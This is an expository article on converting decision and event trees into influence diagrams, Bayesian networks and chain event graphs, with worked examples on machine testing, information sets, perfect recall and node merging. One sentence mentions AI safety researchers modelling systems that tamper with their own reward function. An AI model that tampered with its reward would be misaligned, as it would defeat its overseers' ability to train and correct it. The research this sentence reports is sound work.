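# Translating between event trees and factored graphical models of decision problems

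## Event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A decision problem under uncertainty combines choices an agent makes, chance events it does not control, and a payoff that depends on both. Two common ways to write down such a problem are event trees and graphical models. An event tree starts from a single point and branches at every choice and chance event, so it shows everything that might happen. A graphical model lists the variables in the problem (a coin flip, a test result, the agent's choice) and uses arrows to show which variables each one directly depends on. Statisticians, game theorists, decision analysts and AI researchers use both forms, often for the same problem, so they need reliable ways to translate between them.

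### The two-coin question

The event tree for two coin flips has three coin nodes: one for the first flip, one for the second flip after heads, and one for the second flip after tails. A Bayesian network, the standard graphical model for chance events, has two nodes, one per flip. For ten flips, the tree has 1,023 coin nodes and the network has ten.

A programmer described this mismatch in *Implementing Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, after running into it while writing software that applies decision theories to well-known dilemmas. The software stores each dilemma as a tree of possible events, whose edges carry labels such as a 50% probability or Alice's choice to defect. The programmer suspected that one could convert between such a tree and a Bayesian network by adding an equivalence relation between tree nodes. In the coin example, the two "second coin flip" nodes would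 be equivalent. The programmer asked readers, "Is this a thing? Has it been studied?"

Both statisticians and game theorists have studied how to translate trees into graphical models. Smith and Anderson, in *Conditional independence and chain event graphs*, build a graph from an event tree plus "a set of elicited equivalence relationships". Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, convert game trees into graphical models, and they point out that the tree alone does not determine whether two of its nodes stand for the same variable. The modeller usually knows this when drawing the tree but does not record it there.

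Two nodes in an event tree can be "equivalent" in several senses. Suppose somebody swaps the fair coin for one that lands heads 70% of the time, but only if the first flip lands tails. The two lower nodes still both stand for the second flip, and a network can still give that flip a single node, now with an arrow coming in from the first flip. But the chances at the two tree nodes differ, so being the same variable and having the same chances are separate relations. People easily confuse these with at least two others: having the same future from that point on, and looking the same to the agent who has to choose there.

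### Event trees and decision trees

An event tree is a rooted tree in which each node is a partial history and each path from the root to a leaf is a possible complete history. Shoaib, Riccomagno and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex*, define this formally for a fixed list of variables $X_1, \dots, X_p$. A node at depth $i$ is an assignment of values to the first $i$ variables, each outgoing edge appends a value of the next variable, and each leaf is a full assignment. The probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities on the edges leading to it. The order of the variables need not follow time, so a tree may begin with a fact that nobody discovers until the end.

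Other versions are less restrictive. *stCEG* (2025), which presents software for event-tree models, allows asymmetric trees, in which different branches contain different events. In *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020) attach to each node a list of statements that become true when the process reaches it, so $Y$ can be settled before $Z$ on one branch and after $Z$ on another.

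A decision tree is an event tree whose nodes are marked as chance or decision nodes, with probabilities on the chance branches and payoffs at the leaves. The decision branches have no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing at each decision node. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, traces decision trees to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on games.

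A machine is faulty with probability 0.2 and sound otherwise. An agent can test it at a cost of 1. The test sets off an alarm with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. The agent then either runs the machine, which pays 10 if it is sound and −20 if it is faulty, or repairs it, which pays 3 either way.

If the tree starts with the machine's state, its root is a chance node with two branches, faulty and sound. Each branch leads to a test node, where the agent chooses whether to test. If the agent doesn't test, the next node is a run-or-repair node. If the agent tests, the next node is a chance node for the alarm, and each of its two branches leads to a run-or-repair node. The tree therefore has two test nodes, six run-or-repair nodes and 12 leaves. Each row of the table represents one run-or-repair node. The chance factor is the product of the chance probabilities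 on the path to that node, and the last two columns give the payoffs at the two leaves below it, net of the cost of testing.

| Machine | Test | Alarm | Chance factor | Payoff if run | Payoff if repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | No | – | 0.20 | −20 | 3 |
| Faulty | Yes | Goes off | 0.18 | −21 | 2 |
| Faulty | Yes | Silent | 0.02 | −21 | 2 |
| Sound | No | – | 0.80 | 10 | 3 |
| Sound | Yes | Goes off | 0.08 | 9 | 2 |
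| Sound | Yes | Silent | 0.72 | 9 | 2 |

The agent does not see the machine's state, so it must make the same choice at both test nodes. Game theorists call such a group of decision nodes an information set. For the same reason, the six run-or-repair nodes form three information sets of two nodes each: no test, alarm, and silence.

Without the test, running the machine is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average and repairing it is worth 3, so the agent should run it. With the test, the alarm goes off with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The machine is then faulty with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and running it would lose about 10.8 on average before the cost of the test, so repair is better. If the alarm does not go off, the probability of a fault drops to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027, and running the machine is worth about 9.19 before the cost of the test. Testing is therefore worth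 0.26 × 3 + 0.74 × 9.19 − 1 = 6.58 on average, compared with 4 without the test, and would be worthwhile at any cost below 3.58.

Decision analysts would normally draw this tree in a different order. In the convention that Shenoy describes, a chance variable appears at the point where the agent learns its value, so the order is test, alarm, run or repair, then faulty or sound. The tree still has 12 leaves, but it now has one test node and three run-or-repair nodes, and the agent can tell all of them apart. Analysts can solve this tree by working backwards from the leaves, averaging at each chance node and taking the best branch at each decision node. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa named this method "averaging out and folding back".

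One must apply Bayes' theorem before drawing the reordered tree, because the problem gives the chance of an alarm given a fault and the tree requires the chance of a fault given an alarm. Shenoy regards this as a major drawback of decision trees, because people who build models of diagnosis usually find it easier to judge how likely a symptom is given a disease than how likely the disease is given the symptom. Size is also a problem, because the tree for a symmetric decision problem with $n$ two-valued variables has $2^n$ root-to-leaf paths, which rules out drawing one for 50 variables.

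### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are variables, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of these local distributions:

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$. For two independent coin flips there are no arrows and the formula reduces to $\Pr(x_1)\Pr(x_2)$. If the coin changes after tails, an arrow runs from the first flip to the second and the formula becomes $\Pr(x_1)\Pr(x_2 \mid x_1)$. The two lower nodes of the tree have become two rows in one variable's table, whether or not the rows are equal.

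The network adds a way to read independence off the drawing. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter uses a contest in which two coin spins determine a prize, with arrows running from Spin 1 and Spin 2 into Prize. Suppose the coins are fair and the contestant wins if they match. Seeing one coin doesn't help in guessing the other until the prize is announced. If the contestant has won, heads on one coin means the other is also heads.

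The general rule behind this is d-separation. Take a path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of observed variables blocks the path if the path contains either

- a chain $X \to W \to Z$ or a fork $X \leftarrow W \to Z$ whose middle variable $W$ is in the observed set, or
- a collider $X \to W \leftarrow Z$ where neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ is in the observed set.

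If the observed variables block every path between two other variables, they d-separate the two, which are then independent given the observed variables under every distribution that fits the graph. In the contest, Prize is a collider on the only path between the spins. It blocks that path when nothing is observed, and observing Prize opens it.

Blocked paths guarantee independence, but an open path guarantees only that the variables are dependent under at least one distribution that fits the graph, which may not be the actual one. In Shachter's contest, for example, an arrow joins Spin 1 and winning, yet with fair coins and a prize for matching, winning is independent of Spin 1 taken alone. An arrow therefore only allows for dependence, while a missing arrow asserts conditional independence.

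Genewein and colleagues note that probability trees do not represent conditional independence explicitly, and that a network is more compact when both forms can express a problem. In *Causal Logic*, Shafer (1998) regards event trees as a natural framework for probability and decision theory but concedes that they lack modularity.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with decision nodes and utility nodes. Ronald Howard and James Matheson pioneered influence diagrams, and Matheson (2005) dates their invention to the mid-1970s, when they replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees and "nature's trees" with a single drawing. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) still defines an influence diagram in broadly the same way, as a graph whose nodes divide into decision, chance and utility nodes.

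The meaning of an arrow in an influence diagram depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's distribution depends on the variable at the arrow's start, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a utility node means that the variable affects the payoff. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses.

The influence diagram for the machine problem has five nodes, while the tree had 23, including the leaves. Machine and Result are chance nodes, Test and Act are decisions, and Payoff is the utility node. Arrows run from Machine and Test into Result, from Test and Result into Act, and from Machine, Test and Act into Payoff. No arrow runs from Machine into either decision because the agent doesn't observe the machine's state before choosing, which the tree represented with information sets. Result takes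 the value "alarm" or "silent" if the agent runs the test, and "no result" if the agent skips it.

Once the agent adopts a policy $\pi$, the decision nodes acquire distributions too, and the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(m, t, r, a) = \Pr(m)\,\pi(t)\,\Pr(r \mid m, t)\,\pi(a \mid t, r),$$

with the payoff a function of $m$, $t$ and $a$. For the policy "test, then run the machine if the alarm is silent and repair it otherwise", the case of a faulty machine that passes the test and breaks has probability 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02 and payoff −21, in agreement with the table.

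The numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 go into the diagram as the problem states them, because the arrows into decisions show separately what the agent knows. The order in which one specifies the probabilities therefore need not match the order in which the agent learns things. One still needs Bayes' theorem to solve the diagram, but software can apply it at that stage. Shenoy uses both a tree and a diagram to solve a medical example in which a physician sees whether a patient has a symptom and decides whether to treat. Both give the same policy (treat if and only if the symptom is present) and the same expected utility, 7.988. The tree method takes 59 arithmetic operations and the diagram 49. The difference hardly matters for a problem this small, but it comes from exploiting conditional independence, and Shenoy credits the same kind of local computation with making large problems solvable.

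Daphne Koller and Brian Milch later extended influence diagrams to problems with several agents. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the extended diagrams compactly describe games that would be intractable as trees, and AI safety researchers have since used related diagrams to model, for example, systems that tamper with their own reward function.

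### What a valid translation must keep

The tree and the diagram of the machine problem plainly describe the same situation. To say what "the same" amounts to, it helps to separate three demands on a translation:

- (a) Same outcomes: each policy gives every outcome the same probability in both forms.
- (b) Same policies: the agent has the same policies available in both forms.
- (c) Same interventions: if something outside the model changes how one variable behaves, both forms predict the same consequences.

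A translation can preserve the agent's policies but change the outcome probabilities, as a small change to the machine problem shows. Suppose a modeller notices that both alarm nodes in the tree stand for the same variable and merges them into a single Result node with the overall alarm probability of 0.26, but forgets the arrow from Machine. The agent has the same policies as before, but the outcome probabilities are wrong because the alarm now carries no information about the fault. As a result, the best value with the test falls from 6.58 to 3.

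Adding an arrow from Machine to Act causes the opposite error. The agent keeps all its original policies, with the same outcomes and probabilities, but gains policies it should not have. For example, it can skip the test and run the machine exactly when it is sound, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. Anyone who folds back the state-first tree node by node, ignoring the information sets, makes the same error and gets 8.6.

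The diagram also has more policies than the tree, because its decision rules cover situations that cannot occur. In the tree, the agent faces four situations that it can tell apart (whether to test, and what to do after no test, an alarm or silence), so it has 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies. In the diagram, a rule for Act must cover all six combinations of Test and Result, which makes 2 × 2⁶ = 128 policies. Three of the six combinations, such as an alarm without a test, cannot occur. Grouping the policies that differ only in those three cases gives 16 groups, one for each policy in the tree.

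Hammond and colleagues build this allowance into their definition of equivalence between a game tree and a multi-agent influence diagram. They require a one-to-one match between the tree's policies and such groups, and equal expected utility for each agent. This is weaker than requiring equal outcome probabilities. For example, a tree that replaced the untested machine's gamble between 10 and −20 with a certain payoff of 4 would still satisfy the definition. The weaker condition is enough for finding the best policy, or the equilibria of a game.

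Two trees can agree on every policy and every outcome probability and still give different results under an intervention. The state-first tree and the tree in the agent's order agree in this way, and both give 6.58. Now suppose somebody disconnects the alarm, so that it always stays silent, and the agent, unaware of this, goes on testing the machine and running it when the alarm is silent. In the state-first tree, one changes only the probabilities at the two alarm nodes. The machine is still faulty with probability 0.2, and the agent's expected payoff is 4 − 1 = 3, which is correct. In the agent's order, the alarm comes before the machine's state, so forcing the silent branch leaves a fault probability of 0.027 below it and gives an expected payoff of about 8.19. This is wrong because disconnecting the alarm does not change whether the machine is faulty. Genewein and colleagues make the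 same point with three trees that share one joint distribution over $X$ and $Y$: in one $X$ causes $Y$, in another $Y$ causes $X$, and in the third neither causes the other.

This matters a good deal when the model is used to specify an AI agent's environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams, whose arrows represent cause and effect, and treats a shift between training and deployment as an intervention on the diagram. In one example, an AI weather reporter learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its answers have to match the real weather, it should stop repeating the reading and rely on its prior and the remaining measurements. The designer could not work out this change in behaviour from a model that matched only the original outcomes and policies.

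## Information sets and what an agent knows when it acts

The eight decision nodes of the machine tree fall into four information sets. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) gives a standard definition, in which information sets partition the nodes that a player controls and the player has the same options at every node in a set. If the options differed, the player could use them to tell the nodes apart.

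*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) credits John von Neumann with introducing information sets, and they appear in his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. In a 1953 paper on games and information, Harold Kuhn defined them on trees in roughly the form game theorists use today.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the definition with a hiring algorithm that sees whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working or lazy. The algorithm has four decision nodes, one for each combination of temperament and education. They form two information sets, one for applicants who went to university and one for those who did not. The applicant knows their own temperament, so each of the applicant's two decision nodes is in its own information set.

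### Sixteen strategies for the machine problem

Each information set in the machine problem contains one node where the machine is faulty and one where it is sound. *11.2 Representations of Games*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a strategy as a function from information sets to actions. Game theorists call this a pure strategy, which is the same as a deterministic policy. With four information sets and two actions at each, the agent has 2⁴ = 16 pure strategies. If it could tell all eight nodes apart, it would have 2⁸ = 256.

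A pure strategy has an entry for every information set, including sets that the strategy itself makes unreachable. An agent that skips the test still has an entry for what it would do after an alarm. The 16 strategies therefore amount to only six different courses of action:

| Course of action | Pure strategies | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and run | 4 | 4 |
| Skip the test and repair | 4 | 3 |
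| Test, repair after an alarm, run after silence | 2 | 6.58 |
| Test and run whatever the result | 2 | 3 |
| Test and repair whatever the result | 2 | 2 |
| Test, run after an alarm, repair after silence | 2 | −1.58 |

### A shared rule and different futures

Putting two nodes in one information set makes the agent use the same decision rule at both, but changes nothing else. After an alarm, running the machine yields −21 if it is faulty and 9 if it is sound. The agent has to make one choice for both cases, so it weights them by their probabilities, 0.69 for faulty and 0.31 for sound. Running has an expected value of about −11.8, while repairing is worth 2.

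Merging the two nodes in the information set would require a single payoff for running. Neither −21 nor 9 would be correct. The weighted average, −11.8, would give the right decision, but the tree would no longer have separate paths for the machine breaking and working. The tree in the agent's order can use one alarm node because it puts the machine's state below that node as a further chance event.

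Two nodes can also have the same future and still belong to different information sets. If the machine is faulty, running it after a test pays −21 and repairing it pays 2, whether or not the alarm went off, so the two nodes have the same future. But the agent can tell them apart, and under the best strategy it repairs the machine at one and runs it at the other. Requiring the same action at both would lose the value of the alarm.

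An information set does not include any probabilities. The weights 0.69 and 0.31 come from normalizing the chance factors 0.18 and 0.08, and they don't depend on how often the agent tests. If it tests with probability $p$, it reaches the two alarm nodes with probabilities $0.18p$ and $0.08p$. The $p$ cancels because the agent made the same earlier choice on the way to both nodes, but it may not cancel if the agent forgets what it did.

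### Mixed and behavioural strategies

An agent can randomise by picking one of its pure strategies at random before anything happens and following it throughout, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. It can also randomise independently at each information set, which they call a behavioural strategy. In the machine problem, a mixed strategy takes 15 numbers to specify (16 probabilities that sum to one) and a behavioural strategy takes four.

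Despite the difference in size, every mixed strategy in the machine problem has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability of reaching each node. Suppose the agent puts

- probability 1/2 on skipping the test and running the machine,
- probability 1/4 on testing, then repairing after an alarm and running after silence, and
- probability 1/4 on testing and then repairing whatever the result.

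The matching behavioural strategy tests with probability 1/2. After silence, it runs the machine with probability 1/2 rather than 1/4, because only the pure strategies that test can lead to silence, and half of their weight is on running. Both versions reach "silence, then run" with probability 0.185. In general, one takes the pure strategies whose own choices allow the agent to reach an information set, and asks what share of their total weight goes to each option there. (If that weight is zero, any rule will do.)

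### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

This conversion requires the same pure strategies to be compatible with every node in an information set, which perfect recall guarantees. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, quote Kuhn's explanation that perfect recall means the rules let each player remember everything it knew at its earlier moves and what it chose there.

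A player's record of experience at a decision node lists the player's earlier information sets on the path to that node, in order, each with the action the player took there. Foo and Schipper prove that a game has perfect recall if and only if any two nodes in the same information set have the same record. In the machine problem, the record is "whether to test: yes" at both alarm nodes and both silent nodes, and "whether to test: no" at both untested nodes, so the agent has perfect recall. It never sees the machine's state, but perfect recall concerns only what the agent once knew or did.

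By Kuhn's theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each node with the same probability. Kuhn proved both directions, but Foo and Schipper note that most textbooks state only that perfect recall is sufficient.

The equivalence can fail when an agent forgets. Suppose an agent ships a device in two parts, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, each by either the left or the right road. A thief secretly chooses one road and steals anything sent on it on either day. The device is worth 10 if both parts arrive and nothing otherwise. By Tuesday, the agent has forgotten which road it used on Monday.

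A mixed strategy that chooses "left both days" or "right both days" with probability 1/2 each earns 5 on average, whichever road the thief watches. No behavioural strategy can guarantee as much. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of going left on Monday and on Tuesday. The agent earns $10(1-p)(1-q)$ on average if the thief watches the left road and $10pq$ if the thief watches the right. The product of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$ is never more than 1/16, so the smaller of the two is never more than 1/4. The most the agent can guarantee is therefore 2.5, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin each day, and the two parts then end up on different roads half the time.

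Foo and Schipper describe mixed strategies like this one as unplayable without perfect recall, because on Tuesday the agent no longer knows which of the two plans it is following. It could toss a coin on Monday, write down the result and read the note on Tuesday. But the agent would then know something on Tuesday that it doesn't know in the original tree, so the modeller should add the coin toss to the tree and divide the Tuesday information set accordingly.

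The shipping game also has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies if the thief's aim is to stop the device arriving. The agent can earn at least 5 against any fixed behaviour by the thief, by sending both parts down the road that the thief is less likely to watch. But the thief can hold the agent to at most 2.5 against any fixed behavioural strategy, so the two players' strategies can never both be best responses to each other.

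The gap arises only if the thief responds to the agent's strategy. If the thief instead watched the left road with a fixed probability of 0.6, the agent would send both parts by the right road and earn 6, and forgetting would not lower its payoff. When an agent faces only fixed probabilities and no path crosses the same information set twice, some pure strategy does at least as well as any randomised one.

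This all assumes that the agent knows the whole tree. Foo and Schipper study players who may be unaware of some options. For example, a repairer who has never heard of the alarm test has in mind a smaller tree with only the choice between running and repairing, and their information set belongs to that tree. Foo and Schipper prove that under perfect recall every mixed strategy still has a behavioural equivalent, as long as players do not invent past events to explain how they reached their current position. The converse fails in general, and they prove it only by requiring that a player's awareness stay constant along each path, which they acknowledge is a strong condition.

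### Decision contexts and no-forgetting arrows

In an influence diagram, an information set corresponds to a decision context, which is one assignment of values to the parents of a decision node. Test has no parents in the machine diagram, so it has one context, which is empty. Act has three contexts that can occur, which brings the total to four, one for each information set in the tree. A decision node such as Act can cover several information sets because it represents one real-world choice that the agent may face knowing different things.

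Hammond and colleagues regard the diagram as the clearer of the two forms here. In the tree for the hiring example, dotted lines between nodes show that the algorithm doesn't know the applicant's temperament. In the diagram, the absence of an arrow from temperament into the hiring decision shows the same thing. (Their vocabulary can mislead, since they call a decision rule "mixed" if it randomises within a context, which in Kuhn's terms makes it part of a behavioural strategy.)

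Traditional influence diagrams assume perfect recall, which means that an agent making a decision remembers all its earlier decisions and observations. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A review of representation issues and modeling challenges with influence diagrams*, explain that these diagrams must have a directed path through all the decision nodes, which puts the decisions in order. The arrows that represent the agent's memory are called no-forgetting arrows, and the modeller may omit them because the convention implies them. In their example, an oil prospector decides whether to order a seismic test, sees the result and then decides whether to drill. The arrow from the test decision to the drilling decision is optional, as is the arrow from Test to Act in the machine diagram.

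Under this convention, one cannot represent the shipping problem by leaving out the arrow from Monday's choice to Tuesday's, because readers will assume it is there. Under Hammond and colleagues' convention, a decision rule depends only on the parents shown in the diagram. The same drawing can therefore describe an agent that remembers or one that forgets, depending on the modeller's convention.

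### Limited-memory influence diagrams

A limited-memory influence diagram drops the no-forgetting assumption. The agent knows only the values of the variables with arrows into the current decision, so the modeller must draw an arrow from anything the agent remembers. Such a diagram can describe an agent that forgets, a team whose members share a goal but not their information, or an agent whose designer wants a policy small enough to store.

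Removing no-forgetting arrows can greatly shrink the table that specifies a decision rule. Suppose that every day for ten days, an agent reads a gauge with two possible readings and then takes one of two actions. With no-forgetting arrows, the last decision has ten readings and nine earlier actions as parents, so its rule needs a table with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rows. If the only arrow into each decision comes from that day's reading, the table has two rows.

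Adding a step to the machine problem shows what dropping arrows does to a tree. After the test stage, the agent puts a red or green tag on the machine, and the next morning it decides whether to run or repair the machine. The tree now has 12 run-or-repair nodes. With full memory, these nodes form six information sets of two nodes each, one for every combination of tag colour and what happened at the test stage. If the only arrow into the morning's decision comes from the tag, they form two information sets of six nodes each, one for each tag colour.

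The agent can still get 6.58. It tests the machine, uses a red tag after an alarm and a green tag after silence, and in the morning repairs the machine if the tag is red. The tag replaces the missing memory, but finding this policy is harder than it was with full memory. Suppose a search improves one decision rule at a time, starting from the policy of skipping the test, always using a green tag and always running the machine, which is worth 4. Switching only to testing, or only to repairing, lowers the value to 3. Changing only the tags has no effect, because the agent ignores them in the morning. The search therefore stops at 4.

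When an agent has limited memory, the probabilities within an information set also depend on its own policy. If the agent uses red tags only after alarms, a red-tagged machine is faulty with probability 0.69. If it tags every machine red, the probability is 0.2.

### Ortega's causal reading

Ortega interprets information sets as limits on what can causally influence a choice. If two nodes are in the same set, whatever distinguishes them cannot affect what the player does there. He concludes that "players' moves are interventions", meaning that a move sets a variable from outside instead of letting it follow its usual causes. He remarks that people rarely acknowledge this link between game theory and causality.

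Ortega's main example uses two urns. The left has one white ball and three black, and the right has three white and one black. Someone secretly swaps the urns with probability 1/2. The original experiment then picks the left urn with probability 3/4 if there was no swap and 1/4 if there was. A player who cannot see whether the urns were swapped cannot follow those odds, so Ortega has the player use their average, 1/2.

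Now the player picks the left urn. Applying Bayes' theorem to the original odds gives a probability of 1/4 that the urns were swapped, as though the player's own blind choice were evidence about an earlier event. Ortega instead sets the probability of "left" to one at both nodes in the information set and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, so the probability of a swap stays at 1/2. If the player then draws a black ball, the probability falls to 1/4, because the ball's color is evidence about the swap. He concludes that a subject never learns from its own actions, only from their effects.

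The same correction matters in the machine problem if the modeller takes the probability of testing from old records. Suppose an experienced operator could hear when a machine was rattling, and tested 90% of faulty machines and 30% of fault-free ones. About 43% (0.18/0.42) of the machines the operator tested were faulty, as were about 87% of those that set off the alarm. The agent in the machine problem can't hear the rattle, so the probability of a fault stays at 20% when it decides to test and rises to only 69% after an alarm. Using the operator's 87% would overstate the risk.

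For a hidden state $m$ and an action $a$ chosen at an information set $h$, the rule is

$$\Pr(m \mid h, a) = \Pr(m \mid h),$$

as long as no path crosses $h$ twice. The condition on $h$ is important. Under the best policy, the agent runs the machine only after silence, so somebody who sees the agent run it, and knows the policy, can lower the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.027. The agent itself learns nothing from its decision to run, because it has already heard the silence.

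Ortega's slogan therefore holds only for an agent with perfect recall. An agent that has forgotten why it acted has to treat its own past actions as evidence. In the version with tags and limited memory, the agent arrives in the morning, sees a red tag it put there itself, and should conclude that the machine is probably faulty. If it treated the tag as an intervention and kept the probability of a fault at 0.2, it would run the machine and lose the benefit of the test.

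## Stages, positions and chain event graphs

An information set groups decision nodes by what the agent knows. Statisticians who work with event trees also group chance nodes by what can happen next. Two chance nodes are in the same stage if their outgoing branches have the same labels and probabilities. They are in the same position if the same sequences of labels lead from each node to the leaves and each sequence has the same probability from both.

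A variant of the machine problem with no decisions shows the difference. A firm tests all its machines and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether to fit it with alarm model A or B. A machine is faulty with probability 0.2, whichever alarm it has. Each model goes off with probability 0.1 on a sound machine. On a faulty machine, model A goes off with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.7. The tree has seven chance nodes and eight leaves, and each stage has its own colour in the table.

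| Node | History | Next branches | Stage | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | – | A 0.5, B 0.5 | White | $w_0$ |
| $v_1$ | A | Faulty 0.2, sound 0.8 | Blue | $w_1$ |
| $v_2$ | B | Faulty 0.2, sound 0.8 | Blue | $w_2$ |
| $v_3$ | A, faulty | Alarm 0.9, silent 0.1 | Red | $w_3$ |
| $v_4$ | A, sound | Alarm 0.1, silent 0.9 | Green | $w_5$ |
| $v_5$ | B, faulty | Alarm 0.7, silent 0.3 | Orange | $w_4$ |
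| $v_6$ | B, sound | Alarm 0.1, silent 0.9 | Green | $w_5$ |

A staged tree is an event tree whose vertices are coloured by stage. The leaves have no colour because nothing follows them (Shoaib et al.).

The nodes $v_1$ and $v_2$ share a stage, since a fault is equally likely at both. They don't share a position, because "faulty, then alarm" has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 from $v_1$ and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 from $v_2$. The two green nodes share both a stage and a position.

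Smith and Anderson give a biological example of the same thing. The environment of a cell culture may damage the cells, which may then repair themselves quickly or slowly. A certain gene's expression level has the same distribution after quick repair as after slow repair, so the two nodes share a stage. But slow repair may affect the chance of cancerous growth later, so they are in different positions.

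A shared position does guarantee a shared stage. The probability of a branch labelled $\ell$ at a node $v$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths from $v$ to a leaf that begin with that branch:

$$\pi(\ell \mid v) = \sum_{\mu \text{ begins with } \ell} \pi(\mu \mid v).$$

If every path from one node has a counterpart from the other, with the same labels and the same probability, these sums are equal for every label, which is what a shared stage requires. Positions therefore subdivide stages, and a tree can't have fewer positions than stages. (Smith and Anderson report 32 stages and 15 positions for one of their examples, which must be a slip.)

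Whether two nodes share a position depends only on what follows them in the tree. *The causal manipulation of chain event graphs* (2007) describes a shared position as "a predictive, not a retrospective equivalence". The firm fitted a different alarm on the path to each green node, but this does not affect what happens next. If the leaves carry payoffs, two nodes in the same position must also have the same payoffs at matching leaves.

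### Building a chain event graph

A chain event graph has one node for each position in the staged tree, plus a single node, called the sink, that replaces all the leaves. Shenvi and Smith (2020), in *Constructing a Chain Event Graph from a Staged Tree*, give a procedure for building one:

1. Merge all the leaves into the sink.
2. Take the nodes whose branches all lead to the sink, and merge any that share a stage.
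3. Move one step back towards the root. Merge two nodes if they share a stage and if, for each label, their branches with that label lead to the same node of the partly merged graph.
4. Repeat step 3 until a round merges nothing or only the root remains.

Shenvi and Smith prove that the test in step 3 finds exactly the nodes that share a position. The test only needs to cover one branch ahead, because earlier rounds have already compared everything further down. The procedure can stop after a round that merges nothing, because two nodes can share a position only if the nodes below them do.

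The alarm tree starts with 15 nodes. Merging its eight leaves leaves eight nodes in all, and merging the two green nodes leaves seven. The two blue nodes pass the first half of the test in step 3 but fail the second, because their "faulty" branches lead to different nodes, one red and one orange. The finished graph has these edges:

| From | Label and destination |
|---|---|
| $w_0$ | A → $w_1$; B → $w_2$ |
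| $w_1$ | Faulty → $w_3$; sound → $w_5$ |
| $w_2$ | Faulty → $w_4$; sound → $w_5$ |
| $w_3$, $w_4$, $w_5$ | Alarm → sink; silent → sink |

The graph still has eight paths from root to sink, one for each leaf of the tree, and each path keeps its probability. For example, "B, sound, alarm" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 in both the tree and the graph.

If model B also detected faults with probability 0.9, the red and orange nodes would merge. The "faulty" branches of the two blue nodes would then lead to the same node, so the blue nodes would merge in the next round, leaving a graph of five nodes. So the procedure has to start at the leaves, because whether two nodes near the root should merge depends on everything below them.

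Thwaites and Smith (2015), in *A Separation Theorem for Chain Event Graphs*, work through a larger example. A researcher studies people whose parents had an inherited condition. For each person she records their gender, whether they showed a certain symptom before puberty, after puberty or never, whether they developed the condition, and whether they died before the age of 50. Nobody develops the condition without showing the symptom. She believes that:

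- men and women have the same chances of showing the symptom at each time;
- among people who never show it, men and women have the same chance of dying early;
- men who show it at any time and women who show it before puberty have the same joint distribution over the condition and early death; and
- women who show it after puberty have the same chance of developing the condition as those other groups, but perhaps a different chance of dying early.

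The tree has 17 chance nodes and 20 leaves. Merging the leaves into a single sink reduces the total from 37 nodes to 18. In the next round, the ten nodes with only early or late death ahead of them merge into five, one of which represents everybody who never showed the symptom. One round further back, three of the four nodes at which people with the symptom either develop the condition or don't merge into one. The fourth, for women with late symptoms, stays separate, which leaves 11 nodes in total. The nodes for men and women share a stage but don't merge, because their "after puberty" branches lead to different nodes, so the procedure stops with ten positions and the sink.

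The reduction in nodes depends on how much symmetry a problem has. Shenvi and Smith tried the procedure on seven datasets. Not counting leaves, the largest reduction was from 327 nodes to 90, and the smallest was from 52 to 42. For ten independent tosses of a fair coin, the tree's 1,023 coin nodes merge into ten.

Shenvi and Smith's procedure can fail to merge nodes with the same future when a tree's branches differ in length, because it sorts nodes by their shortest distance to a leaf. Suppose two nodes with the same future each have one branch that ends immediately and another that leads to a further chance node. All four nodes are at distance one, so the procedure compares the two upper nodes before it has merged the lower ones. The upper nodes' branches still lead to different nodes at that point, so the procedure leaves them separate and never compares them again. cegpy, a Python package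 that implements the procedure, avoids this by using the longest distance instead.

The finished graph must keep its colours, because without them the alarm graph would not show that $w_1$ and $w_2$ have the same chance of a fault. Smith and Anderson also draw an undirected line between positions that share a stage. Shenvi and Smith prove that one can unfold the coloured graph back into the original staged tree, so merging loses no information.

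### Shafer's event trees

Chain event graphs grew out of the work of the statistician Glenn Shafer, who set out a theory of event trees in *The Art of Causal Conjecture* (1996). Probability trees are much older, and the book's appendix includes a translation of a manuscript on them by Christiaan Huygens. Smith and Anderson credit Shafer with showing that a tree often captures someone's beliefs about a process better than other models, particularly when those beliefs concern a causal mechanism. They designed the chain event graph to show conditional independence as well. Thwaites and Smith note that decision analysts were already using "coalesced" trees, which merge nodes that have the same future.

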